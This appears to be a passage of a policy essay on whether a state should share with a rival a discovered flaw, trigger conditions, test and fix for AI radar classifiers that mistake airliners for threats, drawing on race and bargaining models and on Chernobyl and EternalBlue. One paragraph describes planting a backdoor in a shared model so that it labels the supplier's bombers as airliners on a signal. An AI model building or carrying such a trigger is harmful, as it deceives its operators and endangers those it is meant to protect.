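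In the most extreme version of the argument, *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares an AI system to a climber whose chalk helps her get higher before she falls, so she lands harder. Likewise, safety measures might only delay an AI system's failure until the system is powerful enough to do far more damage. This conclusion follows only if the system is certain to fail and the delay is certain to make the failure worse. It fits a system that keeps growing more powerful much better than it fits a radar classifier, which stays about as dangerous from one year to the next.

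Even Trammell thinks risk compensation is usually partial. Safety efforts that have been measured tend to do some good, and people take time to change their behaviour. One reader replied to him that AI developers were barely holding back for safety's sake, so a safety measure could not make them go much faster. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected more restraint as systems became more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation reaches a compatible result: if developers already push performance as far as they can afford, safety improvements reduce the risk. State A should therefore worry most about giving the fix to a careful rival and least about giving it to a reckless one, because only the careful rival is holding back and might stop doing so.

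State B shows restraint by having a person check every alarm, but its commanders might drop the check after receiving the fix. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises James Hedlund's review of the evidence on risk compensation, which found the effect in some settings and not in others. It depended on how visible the safety measure was, how effective people thought it was, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they had. State B's commanders would see the false alarms disappear, would want to fire sooner and could change the rules themselves. Nearly all the research concerns people who risk their own health or safety, whereas these commanders would be risking the lives of passengers.

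State A therefore has a serious reason to withhold the fix, or to share it only on conditions. It has no such reason to hide the flaw or what triggers it, because learning about either would make State B trust its model less. Sharing the test could lower or raise that trust, since State B's commanders will worry if the model fails but may treat a pass as permission to remove the human check.

### The knowledge is worth something in a bargain

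A state that gives knowledge away can't trade it for concessions later. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue one dangerous technology. The idea comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

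In this model, sharing discoveries can work where paying money fails. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once the laggard could no longer catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats, so both have a reason to keep their word. When the prize for winning is large, however, a deal is possible only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

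State A could offer the fix in return for a promise that State B will keep a human check on every target, but it would lose that chance if it published the fix. The promise would also deal with much of the worry about risk compensation, provided State A could tell whether State B was keeping it.

Knowledge is hard to trade, though, because State B can't judge what the trigger conditions are worth until it has seen them, and by then it has no reason to give anything in return. They also lose all their value if State B finds the flaw itself. Stafford and Trager left investment in safety out of their model, so it isn't evidence that a state should bargain with a safety measure. Airliners also stay in danger while the states bargain, and some of them probably carry State A's own citizens.

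The fix gives State A the most bargaining power, because a buyer can understand what it does without learning how it works. State A can't trade the knowledge that the flaw exists, because making the offer would reveal it.

### Costs at home

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) writes that existing explanations of why states withheld nuclear safety technology focus on the political consequences of sharing it and the risk of proliferation, though he puts more weight on the technology itself. A minister who proposed repairing an enemy's air defences would certainly face political opposition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians and AI companies have come to treat AI leadership as a matter of national security. This makes even domestic regulation sound like a way of losing to China, and helping China's air force would sound far worse.

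Officials may also fear what their own citizens would learn. If State A announced the flaw, people would ask who had approved batteries that could shoot down an airliner, and legislators would probably demand tighter rules. Manufacturers also have reason to worry about the cost. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

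Officials can equally take the Boeing case as a reason to speak up, because most of the cost came from the crashes. Embarrassment harms officials rather than the country's security, and the 2009 American order on classification forbids agencies to classify information in order to prevent it. A fair charge of helping an enemy is just the objection that the fix makes State B stronger, and the minister should answer an unfair one.

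Ministers may still prefer not to share. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* accepts that government agencies won't publish their safety methods voluntarily, but argues that they don't volunteer for audits either and that legislatures can compel them to publish. Opponents of disclosure would point out that State A's legislature could compel its own agencies but not State B's.

### Why State B might refuse the help

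Even if State A overcame these objections and offered the fix, State B might turn it down. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could use cooperation to plant a backdoor, a hidden way of controlling or defeating a system. For example, State A could supply a model trained to label State A's bombers as airliners whenever they sent a particular signal. For shared verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, but no air force would do that with its air defences. State B would feel safer with a written description of the training method, which its engineers could follow using their own data.

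State B would also worry that State A would learn about its models. Questions from State B's engineers would confirm that it trains its models in the common way, and a joint test might give State A's engineers access to the models themselves. Even if State B accepted the fix in silence, State A's intelligence officers would notice the sudden retraining and conclude that the warning had been correct. State B might also suspect that State A had invented or exaggerated the flaw to make it switch off good batteries or waste a year on repairs.

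These fears are weakest for the flaw's existence and the conditions that trigger it, because State B can check both with its own radars and models without installing anything.

### Hiding the conditions without hiding the test

State A's best reasons for hiding the trigger conditions are that State B could use them to attack State A's unrepaired batteries and to learn what State A's radars see. Neither justifies hiding the whole test, because State A can keep its recorded radar returns secret and share only the procedure. Using it, State B's engineers would record airliners from many angles and in many kinds of weather, keep some recordings out of the training data, run the model on those, and count the errors separately for each set of conditions.

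*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) helps explain why the procedure is less sensitive than the trigger conditions. It argues that a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed, because anyone who claims a system is safe has to rule out such failures. The trigger conditions describe State A's failures, but the procedure does not, and a careful air force might recommend it even if its own models had passed.

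State B's engineers may eventually discover the same conditions by following the procedure, since the two states train their models in similar ways. If they have to gather the recordings first, State A gains time to repair its batteries. If they already have the recordings, State A should finish its repairs before it sends the procedure. State B's discovery would then threaten State A much less and would protect the passengers.

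The table gives a judgement on whether each reason would justify withholding each item from State B.

| Reason | The flaw's existence | Trigger conditions | Test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would make State B stronger | No | Partly, because they point towards the fix | Partly, as a target to train towards | Yes |
| It would expose State A | Hardly | Yes, until State A has repaired its batteries | Yes for the recordings; for the procedure, only if State B could use it before the repairs are done | Yes, until the repairs are done, because it reveals the conditions |
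| State A could use the flaw in a war | Yes, if the failures would endanger only soldiers | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| State B would take more risks | No | No | Only if State B would treat a pass as permission | Yes, if State B is now holding back |
| State A could bargain with it | No | For a short time | For a short time | Yes, if State A has a specific promise to ask for |
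| It would cause trouble at home | No | No | No | No, unless the fix really would strengthen State B |

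## Estimating what silence does to the shared risk

Silence also carries a risk, because State B's batteries keep making the same mistake near air routes that State A's citizens use. State A's officials can use simple arithmetic to compare this risk with the risks of sharing on the same scale and to identify the facts they most need to find out.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose State B's flawed system has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would do 100 units of harm to State A, counting the deaths, the lost aircraft and the resulting crisis. By staying silent, State A accepts an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units a year.

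The fix halves the chance of an accident for each battery in service. It prevents most mislabelling of airliners, but accidents have other causes, such as a crew misreading its orders. If State B changed nothing else, State A's expected loss would fall from 2 units a year to 1. But State B may trust the repaired model enough to put more batteries into service. If it multiplies the number in service by k, State A's expected loss becomes 2 × ½ × k = k units a year, and State A's yearly gain from sharing is 2 − k.

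Sharing also leaves State A facing a rival with better air defences. If the yearly harm to State A from this, c, is 0.5, sharing benefits State A when 2 − k − 0.5 is above zero, so k must be below 1.5. State B could therefore put nearly 50% more batteries into service and State A would still be better off for having helped.

Sharing may also expose a weakness in State A's own batteries, at a one-off cost F. And the benefits last only until State B would have found the fix alone, after T years, because from then on State A's silence would have made no difference. State A should therefore share if

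T(2 − k − c) > F.

With k = 1 and F = 0.25, State A gains 0.5 units a year, so sharing pays if State B would have needed more than half a year to find the fix. The answer changes quickly with k:

| State B multiplies its deployments by | State A's yearly gain | Sharing pays if State B would have needed more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 year |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 2½ years |
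| 1.5 or more | none | sharing never pays |

The formula gives less support for sharing a secret that State B is about to discover, because a short T leaves the benefits little time to outweigh F. If T is 5.5 months, the shorter of the two rediscovery times tried earlier, State A gains about 0.23 units and loses 0.25. If T is two years, it gains 1 unit. However, F is usually smaller when T is short. Once State B's engineers find the flaw in their own models, they will suspect that State A's models have it too, so F should include only the harm from their learning of it sooner.

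State A could avoid most of F by repairing its own batteries first. If the repairs take nine months, the delay loses 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 units, more than the 0.25 it saves, so State A should share at once. If F is 0.5, it should wait. F can be very large in other fields. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of rivals jointly estimating how much damage AI-assisted cyber attacks could do to a country's infrastructure. To take part, a state might have to describe its infrastructure in depth to the people most likely to attack it.

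The annual chance of an accident and the quality of the fix deserve checking before anyone argues about k. If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the fix saves only 0.5 units at k = 1, which c cancels exactly. State A's engineers can get some idea of the true chance by counting near misses in their own records. The quality of the fix matters even more, because State B can cancel out a mediocre fix much more easily than a good one by increasing its deployments. If the fix removed nine-tenths of the accident risk per battery, State A's expected loss after sharing would be 0.2k, and sharing would leave State A better off unless State B multiplied its deployments by 7.5 or more.

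State A could also send only a warning that the flaw exists. If State B then checks alarms more carefully and this cuts the accident risk by a quarter, State A gains 0.5 units a year, as much as it gets from sharing the fix at k = 1. It avoids c, because the warning doesn't improve State B's weapon, and it avoids almost all of F.

The weak point of this arithmetic is k, which State B will choose for its own reasons, partly by guessing what State A will do. Researchers study such choices with game-theoretic models of states or companies racing to build a dangerous technology. The models cover three kinds of disclosure: how capable a state is, how dangerous the technology is, and how to make it safer. A result about one kind can be badly wrong for another.

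### Telling a rival how capable you are

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

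A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would want to be the only one to change. They compared three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's.

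For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the report's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if capabilities are public. Halving both μ and e changes these figures to zero, 56 and 42 per cent, so public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. Complete ignorance is safest in both cases because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks.

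Whether private or public capabilities are riskier depends on who takes the risks. When capabilities are private, weak teams cut safety, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if its closest rival is just behind. With two teams, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e if its lead, Δ, is smaller than e, and full safety otherwise. A leader ahead by 0.2 against an enemy with e = 1 would therefore run an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

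Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, which sounds like an argument for secrecy. But they assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced that assumption with a formula in which luck matters:

P(state 1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e stands for the base of natural logarithms, not for enmity, and k₁ and k₂ stand for each state's capability minus its spending on safety, not for deployments. The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 88 per cent at m = 20.

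Emery-Xu and colleagues found, as described earlier, that openness is safer except in very decisive races. In less decisive races, luck matters enough that cutting safety gives too small an advantage to tempt even close rivals. In the case they plot, with high enmity, openness stops being safer at about m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time. They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which line of research will work.

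The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give are suggestive but don't test their model. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its capabilities. Revealing how few missiles it had might have calmed the Americans, but it would also have exposed the bluff that Khrushchev was using to win concessions.

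The space race illustrates the opposite danger. Sputnik, launched the same month, showed the Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and they hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six bombs without setting off a race. Secrecy may have helped, but few of its neighbours were able to race against it.

None of this is a reason for State A to hide a flaw. If it announced that radar classifiers misread airliners, State B would learn a little about how well State A tests its models and almost nothing about which side would win a war. Officials who cite race models to justify keeping safety findings secret are misapplying a result about capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare only two cases, one in which capabilities are private and one in which they are public, and leave voluntary disclosure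 by states to later research.

### Telling a rival how dangerous the technology is

A hypothetical game shows why a state might want its rival to know about a danger. Two states each choose whether to race for a powerful AI system or pause. If only one races, it gains 10 units and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each state that races adds a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose D units.

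Racing improves a state's position by 10 units and adds 0.1D to its expected damage, whatever the other state does. A state therefore races if it thinks D is below 100 and pauses if it thinks D is higher. If State A has evidence that D is 150 but State B believes it is 50, State A pauses and State B races alone. State A then loses 10 units of advantage and 15 in expected damage, 25 in all. If State A shares its evidence and State B believes it, both pause and State A loses nothing.

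The subtitle of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is similarly hopeful, claiming that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A result in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper also supports disclosure. They let states differ in how much they would suffer from a disaster and found that expected safety never falls, and may rise, as the average harm from a disaster increases. A careful state also cuts its own safety when it faces a careless rival, so convincing State B of the danger would give State A some freedom to be careful.

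But evidence of danger may not stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats deploying a very advanced AI as an option that a state can use now or keep for later. Waiting is normally valuable because the state can learn more, but if the winner takes nearly everything, waiting mostly gives the rival time to move first. The paper describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational states deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. The region grows as the catastrophe becomes more damaging.

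The small game gives a similar result if we change it so that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whether one state races or both do. If State B is going to race anyway, State A gains 10 units by joining in and adds no danger, so it races whether D is 50 or 5,000. If both states are pausing, however, D still matters, because a state that broke the pause would create the whole danger. Evidence that D is above 100 can therefore keep a pause going, but it can start one only if each state also expects the other to stop.

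*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic, but it assumes much of its conclusion. It gives each country a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number measuring rivalry. A country that slows down to improve safety loses ground, so both put less into safety than would be best for the world. The payoff has no term for a catastrophe, so evidence of danger can't change a country's choice in this formula, and the formula can't show whether disclosing danger would help.

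State A's radar flaw is an easier case than any of these. State B would suffer from shooting down an airliner, and it can reduce that risk by checking its alarms, whatever State A does. The flaw also gives State B no advantage for moving first. The pessimistic models therefore offer little reason to withhold the warning, though they suggest that a similar warning about a decisive weapon might change less than its senders hope.

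### Telling a rival how to make it safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), contains the model closest to State A's decision about the fix. Two states compete to be first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can build the level 1 version more safely. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and causes no disasters. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces a state's utility by e, which represents the enmity between the two states and is less than 1.

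In this model, risk compensation means deploying a version that a state would otherwise have avoided, and it can outweigh the safety improvement. In one worked case, enmity is a fairly low 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Stafford and colleagues find that behaviour changes when the risk of deploying the most powerful available version passes about 20 per cent and again at about 17 per cent. Following the rules of the game through for four values of that risk gives these chances that the race ends in disaster:

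| Disaster risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful | about 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | about 17% |
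| 6% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | about 6% |

An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the danger. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both states are already using their most powerful versions and can't become more reckless. But even at 6 per cent, the states are in slightly more danger than they were when the technology was so risky that they left it alone. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so real rivals might do worse.

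In their draft, Stafford and colleagues conclude that it would sometimes be better to hold back a partial safety improvement until research has made a powerful weapon much safer. But when enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most powerful weapons, and then even a modest improvement helps. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states have a reason to prefer it.

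For State A, this means k is unlikely to rise smoothly. State B already has its batteries in service, so it mostly falls in the lower rows of the table, where safety improvements reduce the risk. The main restraint left is the rule requiring a human check. State B's commanders would probably keep that rule after a fix that removes a tenth of the false alarms, but they might drop it after one that removes nine-tenths. The accident risk could then jump, though errors would also be much rarer. State A's officials would learn more by asking which rule the commanders might change, and at what error rate, than by arguing over whether k is 1.2 or 1.3.

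In the same model, a laggard cuts corners if it would hate to lose and its less advanced technology still has a fair chance of winning. Otherwise it waits. If a laggard that is desperate to win catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, so the shared risk falls. Under moderate enmity, catching up raises the risk, because a laggard that had been waiting now deploys.

In this model, sharing a safety method could lower the risk of a version that State B can already build, or it could raise State B's knowledge level, which improves both its safety and its power. State A's fix does some of each. The earlier warning about careful rivals therefore also applies here, but the rival's existing weapons matter as well as its attitude.

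Faster progress on safety also doesn't guarantee that anyone will slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from zero up to a maximum speed. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a moving safety threshold, and a larger gap never makes it less likely. The firms may pace themselves, with the leader racing to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pausing until safety or its rival catches up. But continuous racing by both firms can also be an equilibrium, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

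Sharing safety research could still do a lot of good in that model. Suppose both firms race at full speed from the threshold. If safety advances at 0.5 units a year, the firms are 5 units above the threshold after ten years. If shared research raises that rate to 0.9, they are only 1 unit above it, and so in less danger even though they are no more cautious. This example assumes the firms are already at maximum speed and can't respond by speeding up, which makes sharing look better than it does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

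*Some Simple Economics of AGI* has a more useful implication for safety methods than for warnings. Its countries neglect safety because safety slows their progress, so a method that removed this delay would remove their reason to neglect it. The method would also let the rival develop capability faster, which State A would count as a loss equal to ψ times the rival's gain. This loss is c in the worked example, so c should be larger between bitter rivals, even for the same method and the same improvement.

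### Trading knowledge for restraint

In exchange for the fix, State A might demand that State B promise to keep its human check. The formula can put a value on that promise. If State B would otherwise act as if k were 2, State A would lose 0.5 units a year by sharing the fix without the promise. If the promise holds k at 1, State A gains 0.5 units a year by sharing, so the promise is worth 1 unit a year to State A.

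*The IAEA Solution* works out when such a bargain can survive without anyone to enforce it. In each period, two states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both of them. One discovery will be the breakthrough that wins the race, but neither state knows which. In the cooperative arrangement, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently.

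The bargain guarantees the leader a win and gives the laggard useful knowledge without experiments of its own. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only designs it has already tested. In one case, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead no longer fears the laggard enough to share. When the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 units to 1, the laggard becomes willing to accept a bargain at any distance, but the leader is never willing.

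In one version of the model the laggard can research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. Bargains are still possible in both, but for fewer parameter values than under perfect inspection. The laggard may choose not to research in secret if doing so is expensive, likely to cause an accident that would expose it, and unlikely to produce the breakthrough soon. A leader that can hide its discoveries can share one piece of knowledge at regular intervals. But if its research goes badly, it may run out of knowledge to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

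The main historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that states without nuclear weapons should not receive them. Many of those states objected that the treaty would permanently divide the world into two classes of states. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the final text of 1968 obliged its parties to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons, according to *The IAEA Solution*, but only nine have them.

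It is harder to tell how much of that restraint came from the bargain. The paper cites a dissenting historical account by Dane Swango, who argues that the United States wasn't committed to rewarding states that gave up the bomb. It also cites studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, but states that never wanted a bomb were probably also the readiest to join. The treaty shows that rivals can agree on such an exchange, but it is weaker evidence that the exchange caused the restraint.

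Unlike the leader in the model, State A has only one fix, so once it hands that over, it can't punish State B for dropping the human check. The model's bargain lasts because the leader always has another discovery to withhold. State A could imitate this by promising regular help, such as new test procedures as aircraft and radars change, and stopping if State B broke its word. That would give State B a reason to keep complying, but only if the later help was worth having. It would also work better for a technology with a long series of flaws than for one that a single repair could make safe.

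### Where the assumptions fail

No model here has a state choosing, as State A must, which parts of a shared flaw to reveal to a rival that may not believe it. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. deal with knowledge of capability. Stafford et al. model a technology that becomes safer, but not a state's decision whether to share the improvement. *The IAEA Solution* includes sharing, even of safe ways to operate a technology, but not investment in safety.

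The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. In State B, commanders would choose k, while the foreign ministry would deal with the aftermath of an accident. Commanders who get most of the military benefit and face few of the diplomatic consequences will deploy more than is best for State B as a whole. State A could therefore get a lower k by sending the fix to an office that can make the commanders follow a rule. The same problem exists in State A, where the officials who fear F may not be the ones who would be held responsible for passenger deaths.

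Most of the models have only two players, and adding more can change the answer. Suppose that five states use the flawed model and each has a 2 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would make State A lose 100 units. If all five receive the fix and keep k at 1, State A gains 2.5 units a year, even after losing c = 0.5 for each of them. It incurs F only once, so sharing is worthwhile if the five would have needed more than about five weeks to find the fix alone. If the states were friendly, c would be close to zero and the gain would be larger. But State A would struggle to get promises about human checks from all five, and if one state raised k to 4, the yearly gain would become a loss.

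An airliner accident differs from the shared disaster in the race models, which usually ends the game and hurts both sides equally. Both states would survive an accident near State B's batteries, and their losses could be very different, depending on whose citizens were on board. State A's calculation also leaves out passengers from other countries. If their losses came to another 100 units, the fix would prevent twice as much harm at k = 1, but State A's own figures would not change. A purely self-interested state will therefore share less often than an impartial observer would want.

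State A's own batteries could also cause the accident until it repairs them. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger rises when the loser of a race can also cause a disaster. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. This version fits the radar case better than the one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because both sides have weapons in service.

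The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows the payoffs. Suppose State A thinks State B has a 70 per cent chance of keeping k at 1 and a 30 per cent chance of raising it to 2.5. The expected value of k is then 1.45, which leaves a yearly gain from sharing of only 0.05 units. The total gain would exceed F only if State B were more than five years from finding the fix. An official who considered only the most likely case would put that limit at six months.

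State A can reduce this uncertainty by warning State B first and watching its response. If the response revealed k perfectly, State A could share the fix only in the good case and expect to gain 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 units a year from it, seven times as much as by sharing it without knowing k. In practice the response would reveal much less, because commanders who add checks to a weapon they have just learned to distrust may remove them as soon as the weapon works.

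## What happened when states kept dangerous flaws secret

Governments have failed to make sure their own operators understood dangerous flaws, and they have lost control of flaws they kept secret. The race models leave out the first problem because they assume that everyone inside a state knows what the state knows. State A's calculation leaves out the second because it assumes that a secret is safe until State B makes the same discovery. Soviet reactor designers knew for years about faults that plant operators did not understand, and in 1986 one of the reactors exploded at Chernobyl. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a Windows flaw secret for its own use and lost control of the tool it had built to exploit it. Other people used that tool in two worldwide attacks in 2017.

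### Two faults in the Chernobyl reactors

Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type called the RBMK, which used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, so the reaction could speed up where water boiled into steam. The extra heat then made more steam. Engineers describe the effect with the void coefficient:

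void coefficient = change in reactivity ÷ change in the proportion of steam in the coolant.

Reactivity measures how strongly the reaction tends to grow, so a positive coefficient means that steam speeds up the reaction. In an RBMK, the coefficient could be negative with fresh fuel and strongly positive once the fuel had aged, especially with few control rods in the core.

The second fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most had graphite attached below. When an operator raised such a rod fully, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod dropped, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. In bad enough conditions, an emergency shutdown could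 begin with a surge of power.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, gives a detailed account of who knew about these faults. It combines the judgement of the agency's safety advisers with a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg.

The first warning about the RBMK reactor design came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at the first Leningrad reactor released radioactivity. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. Yet the following May, the ministry responsible for the design set up a commission on RBMK safety, and the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. Engineers installed one only after Chernobyl. Shteynberg's commission found that nobody had told those in charge of running the RBMK plants the real cause of the Leningrad accident.

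The plants did receive a new rule about the reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, regulations after the Leningrad accident required operators to get the chief engineer's permission to run a reactor with a margin below 26 rods, and to shut it down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was there to keep power evenly spread across the core. They did not know that a low margin also strengthened the steam effect and could make a shutdown cause a power surge. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin, and the equipment was about 50 metres from the control desk.

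Engineers found the rod fault by experiment in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown might increase reactivity and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many an operator could fully withdraw.

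In 1984 the chief design organisation told all the plants that it intended to limit operators to 150 fully withdrawn rods. But the limit was never added to the operating procedures, the designers didn't change the rods, and nobody explained the danger to staff. The IAEA's advisers concluded that many people had believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

### The accident and the Swedish alarm

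On the night of 25 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators prepared to test whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could run the cooling pumps. The reactor had spent about 11 hours at half power. Its output then fell to around 30 megawatts of heat, and the operators could raise it only to about 200, far below the 700 planned for the test. To keep the reactor running, they withdrew almost all the control rods.

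Research after the accident found that an emergency shutdown strongly reduced reactivity when the margin was about 30 rods. With 15 rods, it did little in the first six seconds, and with 7 it increased reactivity for the first eight. The operators began the test at 01:23 on 26 April. The water flow fell, more steam formed, and they triggered the shutdown. The reactor exploded moments later. The IAEA's advisers could not say for certain what had started the power surge but thought the rods were probably decisive. They also criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot.

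Secrecy was only part of the cause. The designers knew about the flaw in the rods and did nothing, the regulator was weak, and Soviet computers were too limited to model the reactor properly. Still, the commission thought that if the operators had understood the danger, they might have refused to rely on the margin rule to protect the reactor.

By hiding the RBMK's design from rivals, the Soviet Union also hid it from foreign engineers who might have found its faults. Before August 1986 they had only incomplete descriptions of the reactor. That month, Soviet delegates gave them data on the control rods at a meeting in Vienna. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest the rod effect publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

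The Soviet government withheld information from the Vienna meeting. In July 1986, the head of its investigation had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous", according to documents made available in English in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). The delegates in August conceded some weaknesses (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, Los Angeles Times), but they mainly blamed the operators and did not mention the rod fault. The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this account and had to revise it six years later.

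Moscow also said nothing publicly about the explosion for more than two and a half days. By then Sweden had detected it, as the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) recounts. Radiation rose at some automatic stations on 27 April, but the alarm came the next morning, when workers leaving the Forsmark nuclear plant set off monitors at the gate. The plant suspected a release of its own and sent non-essential staff away. By about 1 p.m. Swedish defence scientists had concluded from the mixture of radioactive substances that a reactor had failed, and from wind data that it was probably in the western Soviet Union. According to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*, the scientists' list of five candidates included Chernobyl, but suspicion first fell on Ignalina, which was closer.

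The Soviet Union confirmed the accident that evening, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, a history by Sweden's geological survey (SGU). The official news agency Tass issued a statement that Christensen (1986) called unprecedented in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*.

An earlier Soviet warning about Chernobyl would have spared Forsmark a needless alert and given Sweden about a day to prepare. It might not have reduced Swedish radiation doses much, because the authorities never thought iodine tablets or staying indoors necessary, and their main measure was to keep cows off contaminated grass. The Soviet silence mattered more as a precedent, and in September 1986 states adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents.

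For State A, the clearest lesson of Chernobyl is about the risk of keeping a flaw secret from its own battery crews. If State A classifies the conditions that trigger the flaw so strictly that crews learn only a rule about checking alarms in certain weather, they may break the rule when it becomes inconvenient. The case shows little about withholding a repair from a rival, because only the Soviet Union ran RBMK reactors.

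### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. An attacker could use it to run programs on a remote computer without a password. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years, that it had produced exceptionally valuable intelligence, and that officials had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

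The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool. Neither has published the date of the warning, but it apparently came in early 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had been releasing stolen NSA tools since August 2016.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
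| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

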